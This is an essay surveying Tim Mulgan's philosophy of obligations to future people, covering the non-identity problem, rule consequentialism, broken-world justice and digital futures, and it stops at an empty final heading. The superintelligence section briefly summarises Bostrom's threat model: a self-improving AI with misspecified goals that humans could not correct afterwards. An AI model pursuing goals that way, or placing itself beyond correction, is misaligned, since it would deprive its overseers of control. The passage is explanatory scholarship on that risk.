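# Tim Mulgan on future generations, broken worlds and superintelligence

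## Obligations to future generations in Future People (2006)

Tim Mulgan is a New Zealand moral philosopher who works on what people alive today owe to people who do not exist yet. He grew up in Dunedin and studied at the University of Otago and then at Oxford, where he completed a doctorate on the demands of consequentialism in 1995. His supervisor was Derek Parfit, whose puzzles about future people shaped most of the later debate. Mulgan became professor of moral and political philosophy at St Andrews in 2005. He still works there part-time and is also a professor at the University of Auckland. In 2022 he received New Zealand's Humanities Aronui Medal for his work on obligations to distant strangers and future people.

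Consequentialism is the view that right and wrong depend on how good the outcomes are. Utilitarianism is the version that measures outcomes by well-being. Under act consequentialism, the simplest form, we should always choose the act with the best outcome. The standard complaint is that this is far too demanding, since anyone with money to spare could nearly always do more good by giving it away. In *The Demands of Consequentialism* (2001), Mulgan argued that rule consequentialism is the best answer for most choices affecting people who will exist anyway. Rule consequentialism judges acts by the set of rules whose general adoption or teaching would have the best outcome. In *Future People* (2006), he extended this approach to people whose existence depends on our decisions. The book starts with the individual's choice whether to have a child and builds up to justice between generations and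 between countries. His later work applies the same approach to harsher settings, such as a "broken world" too poor to meet everyone's basic needs.

Mulgan begins with three judgements that he thinks any acceptable theory must respect. It is wrong to create, for no good reason, a child whose life contains only suffering. It is wrong for a whole generation to inflict needless suffering on later ones. And nobody has a general duty to have children, or a duty not to (procreative liberty). Several familiar theories have trouble with at least one of these judgements, even though all three sound obvious.

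### Choices that decide who exists

*Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity* (Mulgan 2009) is a chapter that restates and partly amends the book. It describes a woman called Betty who has decided to have a child and can have one in summer or in winter. The winter child will be healthy but have a lower quality of life than the summer child. Betty does not care either way and picks winter on a whim.

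Many people think she has done something wrong, but it is hard to say whom she has wronged. A summer conception would have produced a different child, so the winter child's only alternative was never to exist, and that child's life is well worth living. This is Parfit's non-identity problem, and it applies to public policy as well as family planning. As Rivka Weinberg explains in her 2006 review of *Future People*, policies affect which people meet and when, and so which children they have. A policy of running down resources may leave people two centuries from now badly off, but without it those people would not have existed.

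The puzzle is worst for person-affecting theories, on which an act is wrong only if it leaves some particular person worse off than that person would otherwise have been. If we cannot compare existing with never existing, a strict person-affecting theory cannot condemn even the creation of the miserable child. Mulgan thinks that social contract theories, which derive morality from terms that people could agree on, have the same problem. They also have a separate one, because it is unclear what we could bargain about with people two centuries away when we can do a great deal to them and they can do nothing to us.

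Weinberg accepts that the lack of reciprocity is a serious difficulty, but she denies that non-identity is. A contract theory in the style of John Rawls compares how people would fare under different rules, whoever those people turn out to be. Parents who break a just rule about procreation wrong their child, whether or not that same child could have had a better life. This seems right, and Mulgan had moved some way towards it by 2009. He mentions an airline that turns a man away because of his race, after which the plane crashes. The airline has wronged the man even though it saved his life. Mulgan now assumes that some person-affecting theories can handle his basic judgements, so consequentialists must show that they can do as well and that they have something extra to offer.

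### Why act consequentialism leaves no choice

Betty's case is easy for the act consequentialist. She should have waited for summer, because the outcome with the happier child is better. Procreative liberty is harder to accommodate. Raising a child costs money, and Mary Warnock, reviewing the book in *Horizons of moral duties* (2006), asks whether that money would do more good at Oxfam. If it would, the couple have a duty to stay childless. If having the child would add more well-being than anything else they could do, they have a duty to have the child. They are free to choose only when the options tie exactly. Mulgan suspects that, in the world as it is, affluent people would usually have a duty to remain childless.

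Another of his cases suggests that heavy demands are only part of the problem with act consequentialism. Mary and Martha each spend some money on themselves. Mary could have given hers to a charity for disadvantaged people, and Martha could have used hers to create a new happy person. The two alternatives would have had exactly the same value. An act consequentialist must conclude that the two women acted equally wrongly, but most people would criticise only Mary.

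These verdicts rest on the total view, which measures an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. This view leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with very good lives, at well-being 100 each, have a total well-being of one trillion. Two trillion people at well-being 1 have a total of two trillion, so on the total view the second world is better, although every life in it is barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit asks us to picture those lives as painless and drab, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes".

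Some utilitarians reply that lives just above zero must be better than Parfit makes them sound. Mulgan argues in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* that this reply fails, because adding up welfare also gives a strange result for lives below zero. Ten billion people in agony at −100 each have a total welfare of minus one trillion, while two trillion people at −1 each have a total of minus two trillion, so the second world counts as worse. If lives just above zero are quite pleasant, then lives just below zero cannot be very bad, which makes it even stranger to rank a world of them below a world of agony.

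Many consequentialists respond by giving up the total view. Mulgan objects that this does not answer the original complaint. When the population is fixed, the main rival ways of valuing outcomes agree, and act consequentialism still requires the affluent to give away nearly everything. Since consequentialists need a different account of right action for existing people anyway, he proposes testing whether the same account also works for future people.

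### A code to teach

There are good consequentialist reasons for using rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists several: people rarely know the consequences of their options, finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth, and they miscalculate, often in their own favour. They might also stop trusting one another if everyone were ready to break a promise whenever they calculated that breaking it would have better consequences. Rule consequentialists go further and use rules to determine which acts are right or wrong.

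Mulgan takes his formula from Brad Hooker, whose *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) is the main modern statement of the view. For Hooker, an act is wrong exactly when the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the one that would produce the most expected well-being if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker sets that majority at 90 per cent and takes into account any well-being lost in getting people to internalise the code. People who have internalised a rule not only obey it but also feel guilty if they break it and resent others who do.

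Mulgan emphasises how a moral code is taught. He imagines families, teachers and the wider culture passing it on in the ordinary way, without mass indoctrination, to children who have not already learnt a different one. In *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017), he reduced the theory to a single question: "What moral code should we teach the next generation?"

Mulgan's departure from Hooker is bigger than he made it sound in 2006, when he described himself as following Hooker. Timothy Miller (2020), in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, points out that Hooker separately calculates how good a code would be once people had internalised it and how great a burden it would be to get them to do so. Suppose the code requires everyone to live on a subsistence income and give away the rest. Hooker asks how the world would go if nine people in ten accepted that, then subtracts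 the burden of persuading them. Mulgan asks what would happen if parents and teachers tried to teach it. If most children didn't accept it, that failure would be one of the consequences, so he doesn't need to pick an acceptance rate.

### Procreative liberty and its limits

The argument for procreative liberty starts with Hooker's remark about a nephew who refuses to have children. A permission should be judged by what would happen if everyone felt free to use it, rather than if everyone used it. Humanity would die out if everyone refused to have children, but plenty of people want children without any duty to have them, so the ideal code does not need that duty. Mulgan adds an argument in the spirit of John Stuart Mill that people generally live better when they make major life decisions for themselves. He also argues, using evidence made prominent by the economist Amartya Sen, that reproductive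 freedom does not threaten humanity's survival or flourishing. The case holds only if we can be reasonably confident that free people will have neither far too many children nor far too few, a condition that is harder to meet in his later work on a humanity about to end.

Mulgan limits this liberty with what he calls the flexible lexical rule. People may have children if they want to, provided they are reasonably sure that the child will live above the "lexical level" and very sure that the child's life will be worth living. Weinberg describes the lexical level as a reasonably successful autonomous life by the standards of one's own culture. The rule can therefore forbid having a child whose prospects are poor, but it never requires anyone to have a child, however good the child's prospects.

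The word "lexical" comes from the way dictionaries order words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Mulgan claims that once we have enough of the higher good, no amount of the lower good can make up for a significant loss of the higher. If the lexical level is 50, to pick a number for illustration, the ten billion people at 100 are above it and the two trillion at 1 are below it. The larger total then no longer makes the second population better, however many more lives at 1 are added.

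Matthew Rendall argues that ranking good lives lexically above mediocre ones does not solve the mere addition paradox, a step-by-step route to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose there are ten billion people at welfare level 100. Adding ten billion more at 40 harms nobody, and then levelling everyone to 75 raises both the total and the average. Each step looks like an improvement, or at least no loss, but enough repetitions lead to lives of muzak and potatoes. A lexical level implies that this outcome is worse than the starting point, but it does not identify which step we should have refused.

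Mulgan's fallback is to leave the lexical level out of the theory of value and put it only in the code. People who had learnt the code would treat their central projects as different in kind from the smaller benefits they could produce elsewhere, while the theorist choosing between codes would still add up well-being. He presents compatibility with the total view as an advantage. But if codes are chosen by total well-being, a code that pushed people into enormous families would win whenever teaching it raised the total. The fallback rules out such a code only through the claim that teaching it would fail or backfire.

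Mulgan uses much the same claim to address the non-identity problem. Children learn morality from particular people, through rules about keeping promises to them and not hurting them, and Mulgan thinks it natural for children to carry those attitudes into choices about who will exist. The ideal code therefore includes person-affecting rules even though its foundation is impersonal. It also includes a general disposition to be benevolent, which covers the cases that strict person-affecting theories miss. Someone raised on the code would not plant a bomb in a forest to go off in two hundred years, even if they knew that planting it would change who is alive by then and so leave nobody worse off.

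Parfit held that non-identity makes no moral difference. Mulgan thinks human beings could not internalise that view, because it demands complete impartiality, and caring more about some people than others means caring who is who. He imagines two mothers who both make Betty's choice. For medical reasons, Sally would have the same child in either season, while Debbie would have a different child in each. He seeks an intermediate view on which Debbie has good reasons to wait for summer and Sally perhaps has further reasons. In 2009 he admits that he has wavered on whether it is wrong to choose the less happy child for no reason, because he is unsure what a person raised on the ideal code would think.

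A lot depends on what people can learn. Weinberg finds it unsurprising that a theory which excludes counter-intuitive rules as too hard to teach ends up agreeing with our intuitions. She wants evidence of this difficulty, and wants it weighed against the benefits of the rules. She also suspects that children brought up on a demanding morality might find it perfectly natural. Andrea Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, gives examples. Buddhist novices learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self, and whole societies have taught their members to accept human sacrifice. Sauchelli also doubts that the difficulty of teaching a rule is the right kind of explanation. If a man is permitted to spend fifteen minutes counting blades of grass when he could be helping his neighbours, it would be odd if the reason were that the opposite rule is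 hard to teach.

Mulgan's 2009 chapter replies to the complaint about explanation. He holds that morality is a code that enables human beings to live well together, and that the harder a code is to teach, the worse it fits them. He accepts that there could be creatures who flourish under coercion, and says that their ideal code would be coercive. He also accepts that if we met a human community with different rules that was plainly flourishing more than ours, we should move towards its rules. This is a good answer to the charge that the difficulty of teaching a code is irrelevant. But it offers little of the evidence Weinberg requests about how great that difficulty is, and the case for procreative liberty depends on the difficulty being great.

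### When others have not learnt the code

Rules that would be ideal if everyone followed them can be terrible guides when others do not. In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Abelard Podgorski sets out Parfit's example of pacifism. If everybody renounced violence, the world would be peaceful, so pacifism ranks very highly when rules are judged by assuming perfect compliance. But in a world with murderers, pacifists cannot protect anyone. Worse, the rule "be a pacifist unless someone else is violent, in which case kill as many people as you can" does equally well on this test, because under perfect compliance the exception never applies.

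Hooker responds to the objection with his 90 per cent rate, while Mulgan responds by idealising only the teaching. He doesn't assume that the next generation will believe what it is taught, let alone act on it. If we tried to teach pacifism, some pupils would still turn out violent, so pacifism scores badly and a rule permitting defence does better. This seems to meet the objection for ordinary failures of compliance without an arbitrary percentage.

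In *Future People* itself, Mulgan was less confident, at least about how demanding the code would be. He concluded that, outside individual procreation, rule consequentialism becomes too demanding when many people do not do their share, and he divided morality into two realms. Rule consequentialism governs the realm of reciprocity, where members of a moral community pursue their goals together, and which includes decisions about having children. Act consequentialism governs the realm of necessity, which concerns the basic needs of people outside that community. Warnock illustrates the result with a parent whose duty to pay for a child's piano lessons will generally trump the duty to send the money to Oxfam. Weinberg wonders why the difficulty of teaching the code, which limited morality's demands everywhere else in the book, could not also limit them here.

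Podgorski thinks all such repairs miss the real fault, which is judging what a person should do by looking at worlds that person cannot bring about. In one of his deliberately silly examples, a device produces endless benefits if, and only if, 90 per cent of people accept a rule to do a jumping jack at noon. Another device destroys the universe if anyone does a noon jumping jack while acceptance is lower. Hooker's test selects the rule, but following it today would destroy the universe. Adding a clause about avoiding disasters does not help, because we can suppose that the benefits come only if people accept the rule without exceptions.

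Mulgan's version is open to the same objection, since one parent cannot make a whole generation of parents and teachers adopt a code, just as one person cannot make 90 per cent of humanity accept one. He could answer that his theory is meant for creatures like us in situations broadly like ours, which do not include doomsday devices. Podgorski regards that sort of restriction as ad hoc, because milder versions of the devices are everywhere. Even without doomsday devices, the worry seems to remain, because a code suited to a generation in which some people ignored their lessons may be a poor guide for someone living among people who were never taught it.

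### Whether teaching only moves the problem

Kevin Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* (2018), argues that the turn to teaching relocates the difficulty without solving it. His target is an earlier proposal of Miller's, but the argument bears on Mulgan too. Miller had suggested that we assess a code together with a method of teaching and enforcing it, and work out the acceptance rate from there. Tobia replies that no method guarantees a rate. We still have to decide whether to judge a code by its best case, by a plain average over the possible rates, or by an average weighted by how likely each one is. Nor can we be sure of getting the method we intend. In his example a society tries to use Method 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding:

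| What happens | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 (60% likely) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Method 2 (20%) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Method 3 (10%) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Method 4 (10%) | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best case | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Plain average | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Weighted average | 3 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 4 |

Code 2 has the best possible outcome, Code 1 the highest unweighted average and Code 3 the highest weighted average. We cannot determine which of these measures to use by framing the choice in terms of teaching.

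Miller defends the teaching approach against such criticisms. He argues that rule consequentialists have been so preoccupied with finding the right formula for uncertainty that they have neglected the more important question of where in the theory to put the assumptions. This seems a fair reply. If we assume an attempt at teaching rather than a rate of acceptance, we can estimate the result of moral education from evidence about human beings instead of assuming it.

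Mulgan is also better placed than most to answer the question about formulas, because his theory already ranks codes by expected value, which points to the weighted average. Tobia finds that formula generally the most plausible, and he is cautiously optimistic about rule consequentialism. But he adds that its defenders must make some assumption about how closely the future will resemble the present. Mulgan's answer in *Future People* is that uncertainty is a reason to teach general, flexible rules, which leave the next generation room for judgement, rather than a detailed code fitted to the dilemmas we expect it to face.

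## Ethics for a world that cannot meet everyone's basic needs (2010 to 2016)

When Mulgan advised teaching the next generation general, flexible rules, he assumed that generation would inherit a world roughly like ours. From 2010 he dropped that assumption. In *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011) he imagines a future in which climate change has left too little food and water for everyone to survive, and he asks how well our moral and political theories would work there.

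Apart from a short preface, the book is the transcript of an imaginary university course. The students live perhaps fifty or a hundred years from now and are taking "Ancient Philosophy III", which covers the American and European philosophy of the "age of affluence". According to the introductory lecture, *Philosophy in the age of affluence*, this age lasted two or three centuries and ended when humans caused catastrophic climate change. Few books have survived, and the lecturer finds much about us baffling. A historical note explains that a gun was a popular private weapon and that some people claimed a right to carry one.

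Mulgan uses the jokes to argue that our ideals are contingent. He thinks that the right principles depend on the conditions people live in, and that philosophers of our time mistook unusually good conditions for normal ones. In his review of *Ethics for a Broken World*, Stephen Nathanson distinguishes this view from ordinary relativism, which holds that morality varies with what people believe.

### Why a credible future is enough

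Mulgan defines the broken world in *Utilitarianism for a broken future* (2010), a report to the Club of Amsterdam. He starts from what the political philosopher John Rawls called favourable conditions, in which a society can meet all basic needs without sacrificing basic liberties. Most modern political philosophers assume these conditions and argue about how to distribute what is left once basic needs are met. A broken world lacks these conditions. Its resources cannot support its population, its weather is chaotic, each generation is worse off than the last, and nobody can live as affluent people do now.

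Mulgan claims only that human behaviour may at some point produce something like a broken world, and that no one can reasonably be confident that it won't. In an article for the NZ Herald, he calls such a future credible because it involves nothing scientifically impossible and no implausible expectations about how people behave. He proposes that we imagine credible futures and ask how we could justify ourselves to the people in them. He used the title *Ethics for Possible Futures* (2013) for both his inaugural lecture at Auckland and a talk to the Aristotelian Society in London.

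Some readers think this bar is too low. A commenter on *Ethics For A Broken World*, an Overcoming Bias post about the book, objected that we cannot rule out supervolcanoes or rogue nanobots either, so anyone who wants us to act on a risk has to "pick a number and defend it". This is a good objection to a policy, because we cannot decide how much to give up to avoid a broken world without some idea of how likely it is. But Mulgan mostly uses the broken world to test theories, and a probability seems unnecessary for that. If a theory of justice works only in favourable conditions, and our choices might end those conditions, then the theory cannot tell us what we owe to the people who would live afterwards.

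He also makes the stronger claim that our world is already broken if its resources cannot meet the needs of both present and future people, so that we have to choose between them. His reason is that if future people matter as much as we do, the needs of "our world" include theirs, and its resources include what will be left for them.

### Property rights

The lecturer begins with Robert Nozick, an American libertarian whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends nearly absolute individual rights, mostly against interference. People may do as they like with their bodies, labour and property, but they have no general right to food, water or health care, so someone could starve in Nozick's free society without anyone violating their rights. The lecturer finds this talk of rights alien because it comes from a world where "something morally significant really could be guaranteed to everyone".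 People in the broken world cannot guarantee even everyone's survival.

A second assumption concerns how people come to own things. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that people who take things from nature must leave enough for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. In Nozick's version, my taking something must leave nobody worse off than they would be in a world without property. That looks easy to satisfy if property leads to growth that makes later generations richer. But in the lecture *Nozick in a broken world*, the first owner must be confident that nobody in a broken future will be worse off, which is "a tall order". Some people in the lecturer's time would rather have a Stone Age life on an undamaged planet, and past owners have taken that option away. Nozick opposed paternalism, so he could hardly tell them they are mistaken about their own good.

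The lecturer considers the reply that free and rational people would never wreck the climate, but this only makes Nozick's society less like any real one. Another reply draws on the non-identity problem. The people who long for the Stone Age would never have existed without industry, so perhaps property has not made them worse off. But the proviso would then hardly protect distant generations, whatever the first owners did to the planet, and it is hard to see why a defender of fair acquisition would want such a proviso.

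### Utilitarianism with less to go round

Utilitarians do better, since they never based morality on guarantees or bargains. *Utilitarianism in a broken world* has three students play rival utilitarians. The rule utilitarian asks whether act utilitarianism isn't extremely demanding in their broken world. The act utilitarian replies that it always was, and that it is "more plausible now". Peter Singer makes a similar point in a review quoted at Overcoming Bias. Affluent readers recoil from the idea that a sheriff should hang an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill several people, but Singer notes that this idea is not counter-intuitive in the broken world.

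Mulgan prefers the rule version, whose ideal code gives each person a protected sphere in which to put their own life first. In the Club of Amsterdam report, he uses the lexical level from *Future People* to mark the boundary of that sphere. When deliberating, people can set aside options that would take them below this level. The level can fall because he now places it in people's deliberations rather than in the theory of value. Our ideas of what we need grow to fit our resources. Our descendants would drop below what we regard as a bare minimum long before anyone starved, partly through poverty and partly because the loss of species, habitats and cultures would leave them fewer worthwhile ways to live.

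Mulgan (2015), in *Utilitarianism for a Broken World*, argues that a broken world affects moral theory itself as well as its applications. It creates severe difficulties for libertarians and social contract theorists, but utilitarians have to revise their views too. He had already argued in *The Future of Utilitarianism* (2012) that climate change strengthens the case for utilitarianism but also upsets the assumptions behind its most plausible modern versions, and may push the theory "in a more austere and demanding direction".

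One of those assumptions is that liberty and well-being go together. When food is short, any inefficiency in producing it, or any labour spent on luxuries, means more people die. Mulgan accepts that free people tend to be productive, but thinks it extremely unlikely that freedom always maximises the food supply. The lecturer has similar doubts about John Stuart Mill, who expected free speech to lead people towards true and useful opinions. Affluent societies let climate sceptics speak freely, with catastrophic results, but the lecturer concedes that censors might have silenced the evidence for climate change instead.

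Mulgan also assumes that tried and tested rules contain knowledge about how to live well. He relies on this when he says that we should adopt new rules only if we are very confident that they would be better. But we may learn little about living with scarcity from rules tested in affluence, and he agrees that changed circumstances can make tested rules redundant.

Mulgan's usual defence of a moderate code, that a very demanding one would be too hard to teach, also faces a problem. If people in a broken world can bring up their children to accept that some of them must die so that others can live, then people can be taught a much more demanding code than we have assumed. Mulgan could reply that these children learn this largely because they see scarcity around them, and that affluent children would not learn the same lesson from a book. That may be true, but he would need the kind of evidence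 that Weinberg asked for.

### Water for 900 people

Mulgan's simplest case of broken-world justice is the allocation of water. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that 1,000 people each need one ration to survive and there are 900 rations.

| Rule | Survivors | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone an equal share | 0 | Everyone gets nine-tenths of a ration and dies |
| Leave the water with its present owners | At most 900 | People who own no water and cannot buy any |
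| Serve the most productive first | 900 | The 100 least productive people |
| Draw lots | 900 | Everyone runs a one in ten risk of death |

Equal shares are pointless here. Leaving the water with its owners respects existing property, but may save fewer than 900 people if some owners prefer to use it on their gardens. Serving the most productive people and drawing lots each save 900, and differ only in how they spread the risk. The first makes 900 people safe and dooms the other 100, while a lottery gives everyone a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

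Mulgan argues that if a society cannot guarantee survival but still wants a common threshold for all its members, the threshold has to be an entitlement to a fair and equal chance. In the NZ Herald he suggests that a right might become an equal say in collective deliberation, followed by "an equal chance to live or die". He says a survival lottery would be a monstrous violation of rights today, but might be the way to respect them in a chaotic climate. As a precedent, he mentions Inuit communities, which were never sure of having enough food and had to decide at the start of each winter who would stay alive until summer.

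The argument works only if we want a common threshold. A utilitarian who only counted lives might prefer to save the well-diggers, who could find more water for next year. Mulgan's answer is that protected rights give everyone security, but it is not obvious how much security a person has under a lottery that kills one in ten.

### The social contract

Contract theorists already had trouble with distant generations, and in a broken world they also have trouble with people who are alive at the same time. The contract is supposed to benefit everyone who accepts it, but in such a world some of the parties will die whatever they agree to.

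Thomas Hobbes, who had lived through the English Civil War, thought that people should accept a powerful sovereign to escape a war of all against all. But he also thought anyone could resist a sovereign who threatened their life. That seems to allow every loser of a survival lottery to rebel. The lecturer replies that the fear of violent death is not always people's strongest motive, and that a sovereign could cultivate a sense of honour or a concern for future generations so that losers would feel bound to submit.

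In Rawls's version of the contract, people choose principles from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides who they will turn out to be. Rawls did not extend his principles to unfavourable conditions, but a student in *Rawls in a broken world* does. The student points out that Rawls built a presumption in favour of democratic institutions into the original position, and similarly builds in a survival lottery. The parties know they must accept some lottery, and they want the fairest one. They agree that everyone should receive the most valuable ticket society can guarantee to all, unless unequal tickets would benefit everybody.

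The student then considers letting people choose their own risks. A safe ticket offers a high chance of a modest life, and a risky ticket offers a lower chance of a rich life. This could produce a society of workers and aristocrats in which the aristocrats live better but die first when the population has to shrink. Supposedly, neither class would envy the other.

Marcus Arvan attacked this lecture in *Justice as Fairness in a Broken World*, part of a 2014 symposium on the book in the journal *Philosophy and Public Issues*. He points out that for Rawls, a rational agreement is one that people would still keep after the veil lifts, but people who lose a survival lottery would resist. Aristocrats would want to back out in a famine, and workers would resent the aristocrats in good years. Some people, including Arvan, would refuse to stake their lives on any lottery, and the parties have to allow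 that they might turn out to be such people.

Arvan mainly objects that Mulgan never considers the alternatives. Arvan would give everyone an equal right to compete for scarce goods and distribute them in proportion to each person's contribution to human survival. Someone who invents a better way of growing crops would get more, because the invention keeps others alive. The losers would have had some control over their fate and would know that the system saved as many people as possible.

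The book's lottery principle already captures part of this. Suppose that guaranteeing water to 50 well-diggers leads them to find 40 extra rations. That leaves 890 rations for the other 950 people, whose chance of survival rises from 90 to nearly 94 per cent. The unequal tickets benefit everyone, so the principle permits them. Arvan's scheme differs because it ranks the remaining people by contribution too. He admits that someone with paraplegia might not earn enough to survive, but replies that the scheme improves everyone's odds. I doubt this, because a person who cannot contribute has no chance under a strict ranking but a good one under a lottery among the rest. Arvan also accepts Rawls's rule of making the worst-off position as good as possible, which seems to favour the lottery.

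His point about stability is harder to answer. People who have just lost a lottery have every reason to fight, and a sense of honour may not be enough to stop them. But the people whom Arvan's scheme condemns could fight too, and those who were never able to compete would have a stronger grievance than people who lost a lottery.

### Voters who are not born yet

The last two lectures are about democracy. Its affluent defenders assumed that a government chosen by living voters would also serve later generations, or at least not ruin them. The lecturer's world resulted from that assumption. Nathanson asks how good democracy is if it could not prevent the catastrophe after people knew it was coming.

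*Democracy and the future* also raises a question of principle, because if people should have a say in decisions that affect them, an electorate of present people leaves out most of those affected. Singer takes the lecture to imply that no democracy has the consent of the governed, or even of a majority. This is a problem for democrats, but it does not favour any other system, since monarchies and military governments do not consult future people either. Alfred Archer's 2012 review describes a narrower worry, that present democracy may undermine future democracy. A broken world might leave its people with too little to sustain the institutions we value.

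### Answering to future people

In most of the book, the future students judge us and we cannot answer back. In *Answering to Future People* (2018, first published online in 2016), Mulgan considers our excuses. He simplifies the case so that present people can avoid a broken future only by giving up their own favourable conditions. We refuse, saying that nobody could expect such a sacrifice of us. Mulgan asks whether people who have never had favourable conditions would accept that excuse and, if not, whether we should be guided by their judgement or our own.

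In his 2010 report, Mulgan supposes that we insist on seventy years of good health for ourselves, and that the medical investment this takes leaves our descendants with only a reasonable chance of fifty years of moderate health. He asks why, if seventy years is a right, it is our right and not theirs. He also supposes that guaranteeing our own basic needs would force our descendants to hold a survival lottery, and asks whether we should instead accept a lottery across generations. He does not settle the matter, because he thinks balancing such needs is a task for social deliberation rather than for philosophers.

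The blogger at Overcoming Bias thinks the whole picture is "pretty laughable as futurism". Many societies have been poor, and they have almost never complained that their ancestors did too little for them. Their moral codes are mostly about how living people should treat one another. This is probably right as a prediction. But Archer notes that Mulgan is not trying to predict how future people will think, and whether something is a wrong does not depend on whether the victim complains. Even if our descendants never thought about us, we would still need to justify taking the seventy years.

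The excuse that a sacrifice is too great looks weaker to people in a broken world, because we measure the sacrifice against a standard of living they will never have. But their standard should not necessarily replace ours. People used to survival lotteries may have become too ready to sacrifice one another, just as we may have become too attached to comfort. Mulgan's own theory suggests asking instead which moral code would have the best results if we taught it now, when most of the people who will suffer for our comforts do not yet exist. This test at least gives both groups equal weight, though the result depends on how much sacrifice an affluent generation could learn to accept.

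## Superintelligence and digital futures (2016 to 2020)

Mulgan thinks a broken world is only one of the futures we cannot rule out. Technology might also change what people are, or replace them, and the next generation would then need a moral code that covers beings whose welfare we barely understand.

The best-known warning about such a future is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He suggests that people might build a "seed" AI able to improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and this intelligence explosion could soon leave humans far behind. Our fate would then depend on the machine, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. The machine would not necessarily share our goals. In *The Superintelligent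 Will* (2012), Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Specifying a goal we would be happy with is also difficult. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. We would have to get the goal right before the explosion, because we might be unable to correct it afterwards.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that we cannot yet solve the problems AI presents. But he thinks we can rationally expect to solve the one posed by superintelligence, so it should not make us delay progress. This conclusion seems hasty, since Bostrom's worry is that a solution might arrive too late. Ten years later, AI systems are much more capable, and developers still have no reliable way to give them exactly the goals they intend.

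Mulgan reviewed Bostrom's book in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2016. The next year he listed a paper, "Moral Philosophy, Superintelligence, and the Singularity", as forthcoming, but it seems never to have appeared. His published views on AI are mainly in three works on future people, published between 2017 and 2020. He does not seem to have written specifically about AI since. According to the University of St Andrews, he now works on whether there is a God and what we owe to future people, and the papers it lists for 2025 and 2026 are about Anselm and *Paradise Lost*.

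### Life in the experience machine

In the first of the three, *How should utilitarians think about the future?*, Mulgan considers digital, virtual and predictable futures alongside the broken one. He complains that current rule utilitarianism does not accommodate the distant future. He searched a philosophy index for works from 1990 to 2015 with both "rule" and "future" in the title or abstract. Of the 128 results, only *Future People* and a review of it were about rule utilitarianism.

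These futures matter to utilitarians because utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain, and preference theorists think it is getting what you want. Objectivists think certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, improve a life in their own right. The disagreement makes little difference to most everyday choices, because people usually want friends and enjoy having them. But new technology could let people have pleasure, what they want, or the objectivists' goods without the other two.

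In the virtual future, people spend their lives in something like Nozick's experience machine. Nozick imagined a device that would give you any experience you liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He thought we would have good reason to refuse, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them. Philosophers normally use the example to test hedonism. In a virtual future, whether to enter the machine becomes a real choice, which an earlier generation might make on behalf of a later one.

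People in a broken world would have an extra reason to choose the machine, because a simulated forest needs no water. If hedonists are right, they would have found a way to live well on very little, whereas objectivism implies that they might have condemned their children to pleasant but empty lives.

Our reluctance to plug in may be a poor guide, however, because we may simply dislike leaving the life we know. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. About half said they would stay. David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds can be much better than Nozick's machine, because users can make their own decisions and meet other real people. An objectivist could find real friendship and achievement in a life like that. It would still lack contact with the natural world.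 It is hard to know who could judge how much that matters, since neither we nor people born in a virtual world would have lived both with and without it.

### Minds without bodies

In the digital future, digital beings have replaced flesh-and-blood humans. Some might be AIs that people designed. Others might be uploads, which engineers would make by scanning a person's brain in great detail and running a copy of its workings on a computer. An upload could talk and remember just as the original person did, but philosophers disagree about whether it would feel anything. John Searle thinks simulating a mind doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Douglas Hofstadter thinks a self is a kind of pattern that a computer could contain just as a brain could.

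Mulgan says his thinking about digital futures is especially indebted to Agar, who argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading yourself would be a bad bet. You die if uploads are not conscious, and you may not gain much even if they are, because a society that could upload you could probably also offer you a long, healthy life in your own body. Suppose, for illustration, that the bodily life is worth 80 and the life of a conscious upload is worth 100. You should then upload only if you are more than 80 per cent sure that uploads are conscious. If the upload's life were worth 1,000, though, the threshold would fall to 8 per cent.

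Utilitarians can't prefer humans to digital beings just for being human. They count well-being equally wherever it occurs, so they need to know whether digital beings have any. A hedonist would see no value in an unconscious digital civilisation, however brilliant its science. Mulgan points out that some objectivists would disagree. If achievement is valuable in itself, unconscious beings might achieve enough to outweigh their conscious competitors, even though the pleasure in human lives would still count in our favour. Other objectivists would agree with the hedonist because they accept an "experience requirement", on which achievement and friendship benefit only someone who experiences them.

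Some philosophers go further and separate moral status from consciousness. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, cites Shelly Kagan's discussion of moral status in AIs that are agents but not conscious. But it is hard to see who benefits when an unconscious machine achieves something. Suppose one proves a beautiful theorem and nobody ever reads the proof. An objectivist could say that the theorem makes the world better, and that may be so, but utilitarians are supposed to promote well-being, and the theorem doesn't seem to make anyone's life go better. In 2017, a machine that could rival the best human mathematicians was speculation. AI systems now solve famous open problems, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them could be conscious.

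### Perfect prediction

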